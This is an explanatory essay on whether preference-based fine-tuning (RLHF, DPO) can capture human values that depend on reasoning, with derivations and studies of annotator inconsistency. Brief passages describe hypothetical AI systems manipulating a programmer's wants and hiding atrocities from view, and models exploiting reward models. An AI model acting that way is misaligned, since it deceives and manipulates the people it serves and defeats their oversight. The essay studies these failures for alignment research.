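# Whether preference-based fine-tuning can capture values that depend on unmodelled computation

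## How preference-based fine-tuning works and what it assumes

Preference-based fine-tuning adjusts a language model using judgements about which of two or more responses is better. Its two main forms are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO). Developers turned to comparisons because nobody knows how to write a formula for what makes an answer helpful or kind, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer.

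What a person values, however, often depends on thinking, such as working out consequences, imagining an outcome or reflecting on a principle. A click in favour of one response records at most the result of that thinking. This suggests a five-step argument that preference-based fine-tuning must fail. First, what a person values depends on the result of a computation. Second, preference data record only some outputs of that computation, and sometimes distort them. Third, the trained model does not perform that computation. Fourth, many different models therefore fit the data but give different results in new cases, and training does not select the right model. Fifth, those new cases arise during optimisation and everyday use. Judging this argument requires some knowledge of how the method works, including the conditions under which it provably succeeds.

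### From text prediction to comparisons

In pretraining, developers train a large neural network to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across a vast body of text, most of it from the web. The resulting base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) prompts the base version of Llama 3.1 405B with a line about who was president of the United States in 2006. The output names George W. Bush, then continues with governors, executive orders and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answers in two sentences.

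Developers usually fine-tune the base model on example answers before using comparisons. The language model can be thought of as a policy, which is a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses.

To collect a comparison, a developer samples two responses to the same prompt, preferably from the model being trained or a closely related one, and a judge picks one. The judge may be a paid annotator following long written instructions, a user who sees two answers side by side, or another AI model. Some interfaces also ask how strongly the judge prefers the winner. Lambert's *Preference Data* describes an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work, which the company reduced to a binary choice before training. Some pairs need no judge, because a program can pair a correct answer to a mathematics problem with an incorrect one. In every case, "chosen" means only that the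 response was better than the other one, and when a judge picks, both may be wrong. The training algorithm receives a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response.

### Scores from choices

The usual bridge from choices to numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a score $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of choosing one response over another depends only on the difference between their scores:

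$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of being preferred, and a three-point lead gives it a 95% chance. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change these probabilities.

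A reward model is a network that estimates these scores. Developers typically take a copy of the fine-tuned language model and add a final layer that outputs a single number. They then choose its parameters $\phi$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big),$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen response, $y_r$ the rejected one, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over the data. The loss is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one, and large when the order is wrong.

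RLHF then trains the policy $\pi$ against the reward model, starting from a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\, r_\phi(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the expected reward of the policy's responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses, so it is zero when the two models are identical and grows as the policy favours responses to which the starting model gave low probability. The constant $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

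The penalty is there because the reward model is only accurate on text similar to what it was fitted on. The penalty also preserves some variety in the answers. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) reports from earlier experiments that, without the penalty, language models often learn to produce nonsense that scores well.

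### DPO, step by step

RLHF in this form is laborious because it needs a second network and a reinforcement-learning loop that repeatedly samples and scores new text. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that one can aim at the same optimum without either.

Take a single prompt $x$ and write out the KL term. The objective becomes the average of $r(x,y) - \beta \log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$ over responses from $\pi$. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into the minimisation of

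$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left( \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} \right).$$

Now let $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, a sum over every possible response, and define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Dividing by $Z(x)$ makes these numbers add up to one, so $\pi^*$ is a probability distribution. In terms of $\pi^*$, the quantity to minimise is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The last term does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, which is the starting model's probabilities reweighted by the exponential of the score.

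That formula is hard to use directly, since the sum in $Z(x)$ runs over all possible responses. But one can take logarithms and solve it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, which cancels. Now put a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$. What remains of each response's score is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between its probability under $\pi_\theta$ and its probability under the starting model. This is the implicit reward, written $\hat r_\theta(x,y)$. Maximising the probability of the recorded choices gives the DPO loss:

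$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_c) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_r)\big).$$

The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with the implicit reward as the score. Each training step pushes towards a higher probability for the chosen response and a lower one for the rejected response, and pushes harder when the implicit reward ranks the pair in the wrong order. But the loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards. Lambert notes that in practice training often lowers the probability of both responses, but lowers the rejected one's more. Some researchers suspect that the freed probability goes to behaviour that the data never addressed.

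Both routes lead to the same best policy, as a small example shows. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The starting model gives A with probability 0.20 and B with probability 0.80, and judges who see both pick A 73.1% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, A's score is one point higher than B's. With $\beta = 0.5$, the closed-form solution multiplies the odds of A by $e^{1/0.5} \approx 7.39$, from 0.25 to 1.85, so the best policy gives A with probability 0.65.

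DPO starts with both implicit rewards at zero, a predicted choice rate of 50% and an average loss of 0.693. When the policy gives A with probability 0.65, the implicit rewards are $0.5 \ln(0.65/0.20) \approx 0.59$ for A and $0.5 \ln(0.35/0.80) \approx -0.41$ for B. This one-point difference gives a predicted choice rate of 73.1% and an average loss of 0.582, the lowest any policy can reach on these choices. The best policy would give A only 29% of the time with $\beta = 2$, and more than 99.9% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$. So how often the finished model gives the preferred answer depends on the starting model and $\beta$ as well as the judges.

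### Use in 2026

RLHF was the central part of the recipe OpenAI published for InstructGPT in 2022. By late 2026 it is, in Lambert's words, "just one piece of post-training", which covers everything developers do to a model after pretraining. DPO and its variants spread from late 2023. In *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Lambert lists Llama 3 Instruct, Nemotron 4 340B and the Tülu models among the models trained with these methods, but judges reinforcement learning slightly better for teams with the resources to use it.

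The largest addition is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, where a program tests the mathematics or runs the code instead of relying on preferences. The open Tülu 3 recipe of 2024 used about a million example answers and a similar number of preference pairs, but only about 10,000 checkable prompts. DeepSeek R1 trained mainly on checkable tasks but still used preference-based reward models in the final stage. Some recent recipes train a separate specialist model for each domain, then distil them into one model.

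Most of the popular open datasets for DPO-style training now consist of AI judgements rather than human ones. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more, while an AI judgement costs less than a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data are noisy but have little bias, while AI data have little noise but more bias. The leading companies do not disclose how they mix the two.

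Written principles often guide the AI judge. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model decides which of two responses better fits a principle from a list, and training then proceeds as before. OpenAI trains reasoning models to consult its written policies directly. Several groups have an AI model grade responses against a rubric written for each prompt.

Using an AI judge changes who makes the comparison but not the formulas. Using a written principle is a larger change, because it can include reasons that a bare choice omits. The five-step argument therefore applies to only part of what shapes a current assistant, but that part deals with tone, tact and judgement, where no program can check the answer.

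### What unlimited comparisons would settle

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how much comparisons can reveal under ideal conditions. They considered an agent that moves through a sequence of states and collects reward along the way. The return is the total reward, with later rewards discounted. A judge compares whole sequences and chooses between them with Bradley–Terry probabilities, with returns as the scores. Unlimited comparisons of this kind determine the return of every possible sequence, up to one constant added to all of them.

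*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) briefly explains why the return function is identifiable, meaning that unlimited data determine it uniquely, apart from differences that do not affect behaviour. The logistic function is one-to-one, so the exact rate at which judges choose one sequence over another determines the exact difference in return. These differences can be added. If judges prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 88% of the time, A leads B by one point and B leads C by two, so A leads C by three. The data leave open only a constant added to every return, which never changes which policy is best, so they also determine the best policy.

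For a chat model, the prompt and response together make up the sequence, and the return is the score. Since judges compare only responses to the same prompt, the free constant may differ between prompts. This is harmless because, as Rafailov and colleagues proved, two reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt give the same choice probabilities and the same optimal policy. Every Bradley–Terry reward also has an equivalent implicit reward, so DPO loses no generality in principle, provided the network can represent the corresponding policy.

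The result depends on judges making mistakes. A judge who never errs picks A over B every time, whether A is slightly or vastly better, so these choices reveal the order but not the size of the gap. The size matters when a policy must choose between a certain B and a gamble between A and C. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the size comes entirely from how often judges contradict themselves, and Skalse and colleagues stress that their result depends heavily on that exact pattern of error. If real inconsistency comes from fatigue or an ambiguous prompt, the inferred sizes can be wrong even where the order is right.

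The guarantee also rests on several assumptions about the judge:

- One number sums up each response. This rules out cycles in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point out that such cycles do occur, when different attributes dominate different comparisons.
- There is one judge, or the judges are interchangeable. In three well-known projects that Casper and colleagues cite, rates of agreement ran from 63% to 77%.
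- The judge sees everything that bears on the return, and the learning algorithm has the same information.
- The judge does not change. Lang and colleagues assume a single evaluator with a fixed reward function and no shifting internal state.

Unlimited data is also a strong assumption, because it means unlimited comparisons among all possible outcomes. A real dataset covers a small fraction of the prompts that users will type and often contains only one judgement per pair. A single recorded choice has no finite best fit, since the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows. Skalse and colleagues observe that the data give no guarantee when a deployed model meets situations very different from those in training. The learned reward there depends mostly on how the learning algorithm tends to generalise.

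None of these conditions concerns how the judge arrived at a choice. If the score is a fixed function of what the judge and the model both see, the theorem implies that the method recovers it, whether the judge decided instantly or after a week of thought. The computation behind a person's values therefore defeats the method only if it breaks one of the conditions or exceeds what the network can represent.

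## What it means for values to depend on a computation

The claim that values depend on a computation is a problem for preference-based fine-tuning if it means that what a person values in a new case depends on working something out about that case, and that no list of the person's earlier verdicts determines the answer. This is narrower than the claim that values depend on some computation, which is trivially true because every judgement comes from a process in the brain.

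*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes how American law once gave landowners control of everything above their land, up to an indefinite height. After the aeroplane was invented, this doctrine would have exposed the operator of a cross-country flight to countless trespass suits. Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. A dispute about an overhanging roof is equally consistent with the rules "owners control the air without limit" and "owners control as much air as they have a use for". To choose between them, one has to ask why people wanted owners to control the air.

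Sotala criticizes the economist's idea of a preference, which treats a person as a black box that takes in a situation and returns a choice. Economists like the idea because it doesn't require them to know anyone's reasons. But without those reasons, it offers no way to extend old preferences to new circumstances. Several accounts try to describe what happens inside the box, but they disagree.

### A fixed question

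The philosopher Toby Ord summarized Yudkowsky's view as the claim that "I should do X" means that I would try to do X if I were fully informed. Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, rejected this summary in *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008). He held that "right" names a particular question, and that what a person wants is at most a guess at the answer.

To show why the difference matters, he imagines a powerful AI built on the principle "do what I want". Its scoring rule awards one point per unit of something the programmer weakly wants, and two points per unit of something the programmer strongly wants. If the programmer weakly wants something scarce, the AI's best plan is to make the programmer strongly want something plentiful, such as iron atoms, and then supply it. If the rule ignored the strength of wants, the AI would still gain by making the programmer want whatever is easiest to guarantee.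 The designers also cannot forbid the AI to change the programmer, since even talking to people changes them.

People offered a future in which someone has rewired them to love iron do not call it a good one. Yudkowsky compares two calculators. When someone presses 2, + and 3, the first calculates the sum of 2 and 3, and can get it wrong. The second calculates what it will display, so whatever it displays is correct. He argues that people resemble the first calculator. They ask something like "What will save my people? How can we all have more fun?", followed by about a thousand other things, and they cannot state the full question. Moral argument may change a person's ultimate values, and even their idea of what counts as a moral argument, but these changes depend on the person's particular starting point.

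A reward model predicts which response a judge would choose, and the judge may not choose the better one. In a single round of RLHF, the judgements are collected before the policy is trained, so the policy cannot raise its score by influencing the judges. That protection weakens when developers collect new judgements from people who have been talking to the model.

Yudkowsky's view assumes that a brain embodies one such question. There may be no single question to copy if people construct many of their preferences on the spot, or if the same person would arrive at different idealised values by reflecting in different ways.

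### Values that reach past the evidence

If values are the output of a computation, something must be its input. The alignment researcher Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that the inputs are mostly latent variables, meaning things that a person's model of the world contains but that the senses do not directly reveal. The happiness of a stranger is one. He models a person as an ideal reasoner who chooses the action $a$ that maximises

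$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,u(X) \mid do(a)\,\big].$$

Here $X$ stands for all the variables in the person's world model, $u$ for how much the person values each way those variables might turn out, and $do(a)$ for taking the action. The formula contains an expectation because the person never observes most of $X$. The person therefore chooses based on an estimate of $u(X)$, but cares about its actual value. For example, someone who wants other people to be happy wants more than for them to look happy.

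Wentworth's example comes close to preference-based training. An AI shows a person pictures from different possible worlds and asks for a ranking. A genocide is taking place in some of these worlds, but few of the pictures show it. Suppose there are 100 worlds, ten of them contain a genocide, and pictures from only two of those ten show mass graves. The person ranks those two at the bottom and the other 98 equal. A rule that penalises visible graves reproduces the ranking exactly. A rule that penalises genocide, which is what the person cares about, misplaces the other eight genocide worlds. The wrong rule fits the data better, and more pictures of the same kind would only add evidence for it. An AI that optimised for the learned rule would hide mass killings from view.

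If the person ranks the AI's possible actions instead, they have to forecast what each action would do, using a world model that may be inaccurate or may not include the action at all. Wentworth gives the example of how genetic engineering would have looked to a premodern thinker.

Another difficulty is that some values never enter a choice. In lazy evaluation, a program computes a value only when another part of the program requests it, so it can represent an infinite list in finite memory by storing a rule that generates the entries. Wentworth thinks people treat both the world and their values this way. If total value is a sum $\sum_i f(X_i)$ and a decision affects only $X_3$, the person need only compare $f(X_3)$ under each option. Most people can't predict any effect of their choices on a given stranger in Mumbai, so they never work out how much that stranger's happiness matters to them,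 although it does matter. Observing their choices, for however long, would therefore not reveal how much it matters.

Lazy evaluation does not by itself harm fine-tuning, because judges can compare two answers without working out the total value of the world, and the Bradley–Terry model also uses only differences in value. It causes harm when a trained model's actions affect things that no judge had reason to compare.

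The "pointers" in the title are the links between a person's latent variables and whatever they refer to in the world, if anything. For example, some people care about the happiness of ghosts. An AI that adopts their model of the world will make bad predictions, but a better model may contain nothing that this value refers to. One reviewer of Wentworth's post objected that people learn, so they are better described as holding many hypotheses than one fixed model. Their values must then make sense under all these hypotheses, and the reviewer proposes a loose core model that every hypothesis refines. This makes the problem look more tractable, although someone would still have to find the core model.

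### Rules as stored bargains

*Resource-rational contractualism* (Levine, Chater and colleagues, 2024) gives a psychological account of how people get from beliefs about the world to moral judgments. It draws on contractualism, the family of moral theories in which the right arrangement is one that the people affected would agree to under suitable conditions. Negotiating every decision with everyone it affects would take far too long, so, according to the paper, people use quicker methods that usually come close to the agreement that negotiation would produce.

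The Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula, illustrates the ideal. Rational parties choose the division that maximises the product of their gains. Suppose two people divide ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. Giving all ten to the second person produces the largest total, $20, but the first gains nothing and has no reason to agree. An even split gives them $5 and $10, which yields the highest possible product, 50.

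People can simulate a bargain instead of actually negotiating. Someone who wonders whether to take a granola bar from an absent colleague's desk can ask themselves what the colleague would say. Levine, Chater and colleagues call this virtual bargaining. A related method, universalisation, is to ask what would happen if everybody did the same. Reusing an earlier result takes the least effort. On this account, a moral rule is often a stored approximation of what people would agree to case by case, and it is worth using as long as the effort it saves outweighs the mistakes it causes. The theory predicts that people will return to the more laborious methods when a situation is unusual, when the stakes are high, or when they suspect that a new negotiation would benefit them.

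There is some experimental support. *When rules are over-ruled* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) described someone who could earn a large sum by painting a neighbour's house blue while the neighbour could not be contacted. Under virtual bargaining, the painting is permissible if the neighbour's share of the money is big enough that the neighbour would have agreed. This account predicted participants' judgements better than a rule or a calculation of total welfare did.

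Queues have attracted particular attention because their rule is simple but has many exceptions. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, wrote 25 short scenarios set at a deli, a bathroom and airport security, and analysed answers from 301 people. The verdicts did not fit either of two simple rules. "Don't cut in" would predict near-unanimous refusal, and "You may cut in if you don't want the main service" would split the scenarios cleanly in two. Of the questions asked about each scenario, the one about what would follow if everybody in that situation cut in correlated most strongly with the verdicts. *Moral flexibility in applying queuing norms can be explained by contractualist principles* also models such verdicts with universalisation, virtual bargaining and reasoning about what a queue is for.

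Mixed verdicts across a group could come from individuals who each apply a different simple rule, and a correlation with universalisation does not show that anyone universalised before answering.

The theory also has limits, several of which Levine, Chater and colleagues concede. It does not explain why people condemn acts that harm nobody, or why they feel bound to care for their own children. It also struggles to explain why many people think workers are wronged when they agree to exploitation because they have no better option. Lloyd, in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, adds the problem of judgements about creatures and people who cannot bargain. Lieder, Cheung and Maier, in *What is Morality for?*, propose that moral shortcuts might equally approximate the best overall consequences, so contractualism may not be the only ideal that fits. In *Agreements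 and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues use such criticisms to revise the theory.

Which ideal the rules approximate makes little difference for fine-tuning. If rules are stored results of any more laborious process, they will be wrong in some cases, and identifying those cases requires that process or something equivalent to it. *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026) makes a more relevant criticism, arguing that computing capacity alone does not determine whether people use a stored rule or a more demanding method. If so, a preference dataset mixes habitual verdicts with considered ones, and the difficulty of a question is a poor guide to which kind of verdict it received.

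### Values as learned associations

Some accounts locate values in a computation other than deliberation. Sotala suggests that human values are concepts that group together situations in which a person received rewards in the past, and that the brain marks these concepts with good or bad feeling. The feeling depends on the person's present state as well as on memory. For example, rats usually dislike and avoid an intensely salty taste. When researchers deprive them of salt, the rats start to want it even before they have tasted it in their new condition, whereas a prediction based on their past choices would have been that they would keep avoiding it.

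In a more speculative version of this idea, language and culture play the main role. People pick up concepts such as honesty and fairness from what others say, much as a language model learns from text, and the brain's reward system then attaches good or bad feelings to them. When people plan, they ask what an honest or fair person would do. On this view, a person's values can shift when new experience rearranges the concepts, and the brain has no fixed list of values to consult.

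If that is roughly right, the computation behind values is largely generalisation from learned concepts rather than a simulated negotiation. Neural networks also generalise from learned concepts, so the case against fine-tuning depends on whether they generalise in the same way as people.

### Three things "unmodelled" can mean

A computation can be absent from the data, from the assumed model of choice, or from the trained network. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that helps to tell these apart. A town bans noise after 10 p.m. On New Year's Eve, a household holds a loud party. It has invited all the affected neighbours, and they have all agreed to the noise. A police officer who did not know this would reasonably enforce the ban, but someone who knew it and understood the ban's purpose would make an exception.

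Now imagine training a model on people's judgements about such parties.

- Missing from the data: the records give the hour, the volume and the verdict but leave out the neighbours' consent. Or they mention consent but include no party to which everyone consented.
- Missing from the assumed model of choice: the records do mention consent, but some judges overlooked it or took it for a lie. The Bradley–Terry model has no place for a mistaken belief, so training treats their verdicts as signs that consent matters less than it does.
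- Missing from the trained network: the records are complete and the statistical assumptions hold, but the network has learned to react to the hour and does not work out what the neighbours would accept.

The remedies have little in common. Developers can fill a gap in the data by giving the model more information or collecting other cases. They can correct a wrong model of choice with a better account of how judges make mistakes. If the problem is in the network, different training or more room to reason before answering may help. Something missing from one of these places may be present in another. For example, a network may have learned from its pretraining text that consent excuses noise, even if no preference pair mentions consent. A network may also ignore the judges' reasons even when the dataset contains them in full.

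### Matching answers and working them out

The third kind of absence also raises the question of whether a network has to carry out the same computation as people or only reach the same answers.

Suppose two students multiply 37 by 48. One adds up 48 thirty-sevens, and the other multiplies 37 by 50 and subtracts 74. Both get 1,776, and both methods are valid. A third student has memorised a sheet of answers that includes this one. If we ask only questions from the sheet, we can't tell the three students apart. But the third can't answer 37 times 49, because it isn't on the sheet.

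A trained model needs to match a person's judgements across the cases that matter, including those nobody recorded, but it need not reproduce the steps by which the person reaches them. A complete table of answers would match them without any thinking, but complete tables do not exist. If 20 yes-or-no features describe a case, there are 1,048,576 possible cases. A record of 10,000 distinct cases covers less than 1% of them and leaves 1,038,576 open. Even if every verdict is yes or no, $2^{1{,}038{,}576}$ different tables agree with the person on everything in the record. They range from one that is right everywhere to one that is wrong about every unrecorded case, and tests on recorded cases cannot distinguish them.

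Unlike lookup tables, neural networks carry patterns from one case to another, and we can't infer which patterns they carry from the number of possible tables. Levine, Franklin and colleagues suggest that RLHF can be seen as presenting cases paired with judgements and then looking for the closest analogy. This describes the training problem and leaves open what happens inside a network, but it indicates where to expect mistakes. Awad and colleagues warn that systems trained on examples will make mistakes when a legitimate exception looks very different from anything in the training set.

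A model that has stored the rule "do not jump the queue" agrees with most people that a customer who has just walked in for a sandwich should wait, and that one who is in a hurry should too. But if a customer comes back to the counter because the café gave her the wrong coffee, she must go to the back under the rule, while a simulated bargain would let her go ahead. Levine, Chater and colleagues point out that skipping the queue might benefit her and the hurried customer equally, so the size of the benefit cannot explain the difference. Their explanation is that a queue shares out both waiting and coffee, and she has already done the waiting for her coffee. The other customers would want the same treatment in her place.

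A developer could also store the exception, but would have to decide what it was. "Brief interruptions are fine" covers the wrong coffee and the deli customer in Awad and colleagues' study who has dropped a spoon. But it would also let a customer go ahead to get another soda. Awad and colleagues expect people to refuse the soda but allow a refill of tap water, even though the soda might take no longer. "Anyone who isn't buying may go ahead" gives the expected answer for both drinks, but it would turn away a diabetic who urgently needs sugar.

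One can keep adding such patches for a long time, and a large enough dataset may contain most of them. A sharper test keeps the surface details of a case the same and changes the reason behind them. Suppose the customer has the wrong coffee because she changed her mind after ordering. Simulating the bargain now leads to a refusal, but a stored exception for wrong coffees still lets her through. Levine, Franklin and colleagues found that some language models can simulate such bargains when prompted, so a network could end up with something other than a stored rule.

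### The argument in full

The five-step argument works only if all five premises hold for the same cases. If users never raise the questions that call for long reflection, or if the data on those questions happen to be rich, the argument does not show that fine-tuning fails. The claim that fine-tuning "must" fail also requires premises that are always true. Premises that are usually true would show only that it often fails, which is a more believable conclusion.

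1. In some cases, what a person values is the result of a computation over facts, forecasts or reflections, and the person's past verdicts do not fix that result. A short rule about visible features of the prompt and response would refute this if it predicted people's considered verdicts in new cases as well as any simulation of their reasoning. The premise would also fail if the computation had no settled result. That would be cold comfort to developers, who would then have no definite target to hit.

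2. Preference data record only some outputs of the computation, and sometimes distort them. Nobody can deny the incompleteness, since every dataset is finite. Opponents can deny that it matters, if they can show that the records cover the relevant kinds of case, that the judges had the facts and finished thinking, and that the assumed model of choice describes their mistakes.

3. The trained model does not carry out this computation, or any other that gives the same results in these cases. The evidence against this premise would have to come from cases where a stored rule and the underlying process give different answers. The model would have to side with the process, change its answer when a relevant fact changed, and keep it when an irrelevant one did. People who reply that a capable AI will already know what we mean are attacking this premise. They need to show as well that the knowledge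 governs the model's responses, since a network could contain it and act on something else.

4. Many models therefore fit the data but disagree on new cases, and training does not select the right one. The lookup table establishes the disagreement. Whether training selects badly is an empirical matter, and it depends on the pretrained model from which training starts. To refute the premise, researchers could train many times, with different random seeds and different samples of judgements, and test the results on cases chosen to separate the candidate rules. If the models agreed with people there, the premise would be in trouble. But if the network cannot represent the right computation at all, no method of selection will find it.

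5. Optimisation and use reach those new cases. Users bring them along in prompts that no developer foresaw. Optimisation finds them by searching for high-scoring responses, some of which resemble nothing that a judge ever saw. A critic could answer that the KL penalty, restrictions on use or fresh judgements keep the model where the candidate rules agree, or that the remaining mistakes are too few or too small to matter. Suppose one conversation in a hundred raises a new case and the model gets a tenth of those wrong. One mistake in a thousand conversations may be tolerable in an assistant that recommends restaurants, and much less so in one that can move money.

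## Whether there is a settled computation to capture

Fine-tuning can copy the results of a computation only if the computation has results. The first premise of the five-step argument assumes that it does. That premise fails for a person who would answer differently next week, or who would reach another conclusion after hearing the same arguments in a different order.

### Answers without opinions

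In the late 1950s, interviewers asked the same Americans the same political questions every two years. The political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that, on several issues, one round of answers barely predicted the next. He concluded that many people had no opinion but answered anyway, giving what researchers call non-attitudes. According to Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues in *Position* (2026), people do this to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and survey results shift dramatically when "I don't know" is an option. But Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, blamed much of the instability on vague questions and argued that attitudes look far steadier after allowing for measurement error.

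People often have some basis for a preference but no finished ranking. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that they then construct a preference when asked, using whatever considerations come to mind. The best-known evidence is the preference reversal, which he and Sarah Lichtenstein had demonstrated in 1971. Offered a likely small prize or an unlikely large one, many people choose the likely prize but put a higher price on the unlikely one. The two answers would agree if both came from a settled ranking. So two developers, one collecting choices and the other collecting ratings, might train on opposite rankings from the same people. People also make different decisions about the same treatment depending on whether it is described as having a "90% survival rate" or a "10% mortality rate".

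The Bradley–Terry model allows for judges who don't always make the same choice. If a judge picks answer A over answer B in 75% of trials, the model scores A about 1.1 points higher. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this is often a fair interpretation, since the judge may be weighing accuracy against warmth and usually favouring accuracy. But a judge with no preference, who always picks the answer at the top of the screen, also chooses A 75% of the time if A appears there in three trials out of four. The two judges can't be distinguished if position isn't recorded, though randomising it would bring the indifferent judge down to 50% and leave the other at 75%.

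### Asking annotators twice

Most preference datasets can't show how common this is, because the same person rarely judges the same thing twice. Ghafouri and colleagues found two that allow a check. In PRISM, people talk with language models and score the replies on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 people rate how harmful a prompt is, from 0 to 100. The researchers used a text-similarity model to find pairs of closely related items scored by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 points or more. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

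Both figures overstate the problem. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs had identical replies, and people need not score different replies the same. In PluriHarms, 392 of the 673 comparisons were between prompts that the researchers considered unequally harmful.

In 44 of the PRISM cases, a person gave different scores to the same reply, from the same model, to the same prompt. One annotator scored a routine "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as mistakes such as careless reading, and one as a real but unsettled view. These counts cover only inconsistent cases, so we can't use them to estimate what fraction of all judgements are non-attitudes. The labels also depend on the researchers'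 opinion of whether there was anything to prefer. And since PRISM scores come from live conversations, a "You're welcome" might deserve a higher score after good advice than after bad.

PluriHarms contains three pairs of prompts that make the same request in different words. In 47 of 281 comparisons (16.7%), an annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a paraphrase of it. The average rating for that pair also fell, from 79.6 to 64.7. For a pair about reverse-engineering software, 22% of annotators changed their rating by more than 30 points, but the averages were 48.2 and 49.3. Averaging over many annotators would therefore remove the effect of wording for the software pair but not for the reactor pair.

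The study's main results show what happens when a developer removes inconsistent annotators. For each person, the researchers measured how much the ratings varied among prompts on the same theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and divided this by the variation in random sets of that person's ratings. They then simulated panels of five and used the majority vote to decide whether each prompt was harmful. Dropping the annotators with high ratios flipped the verdict for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half also rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half did.

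The 13 points are the gap between the two halves, although the paper's abstract describes them as the effect of filtering. Dropping one of two equal halves moves the overall average by half the gap, or about 6.6 points. Some verdicts also flip just because the panel is different. Verdicts changed for 17 prompts when only the more consistent annotators voted, and for 11 when only the less consistent ones did.

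More worryingly, the ratio compares ratings of different prompts. Someone who rates a mild prompt about theft 10 and a vicious one 90 varies more within the theme than someone who rates both 90, and has arguably paid closer attention. So the finding that "consistent" people see more harm may partly reflect people who rate everything on a theme as very harmful. The repeated and reworded items are better evidence of unstable judgement, but there are few of them.

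Both datasets also consist of scores, whereas fine-tuning mostly uses choices. An annotator who scores everything 20 points lower on Mondays would still choose the same reply from any pair. Ghafouri and colleagues hold that many comparisons reflect real preferences, especially where one response is clearly better, and they leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. Their evidence casts doubt on the first premise for contested and trivial questions, but not for a good deal of ordinary work.

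An annotator whose overall scores vary may still judge individual qualities consistently. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose that people decide in three stages. People evaluate the options against separate concepts such as honesty or kindness, weigh those evaluations against one another where they can, and then act on the resulting order, which may leave some options unranked. The annotator who scored the Kanye reply at 87 and 54 may have thought it balanced and evasive both times, but weighted the two qualities differently. If so, the annotator might have given consistent answers to separate questions about balance and evasiveness, although a developer would still have to decide how to combine those answers.

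### Which reflection, and in what order

Another response to unstable answers is to ask what a person would conclude after learning the facts and thinking them through. Philosophers use the name idealising subjectivism for the general view that you should value whatever an idealised version of you would value. This would give fine-tuning a target again, though one far from the answers people actually give. Yudkowsky's idea that each person embodies a fixed question needs a similar idealisation, because somebody has to be able to work out the answer.

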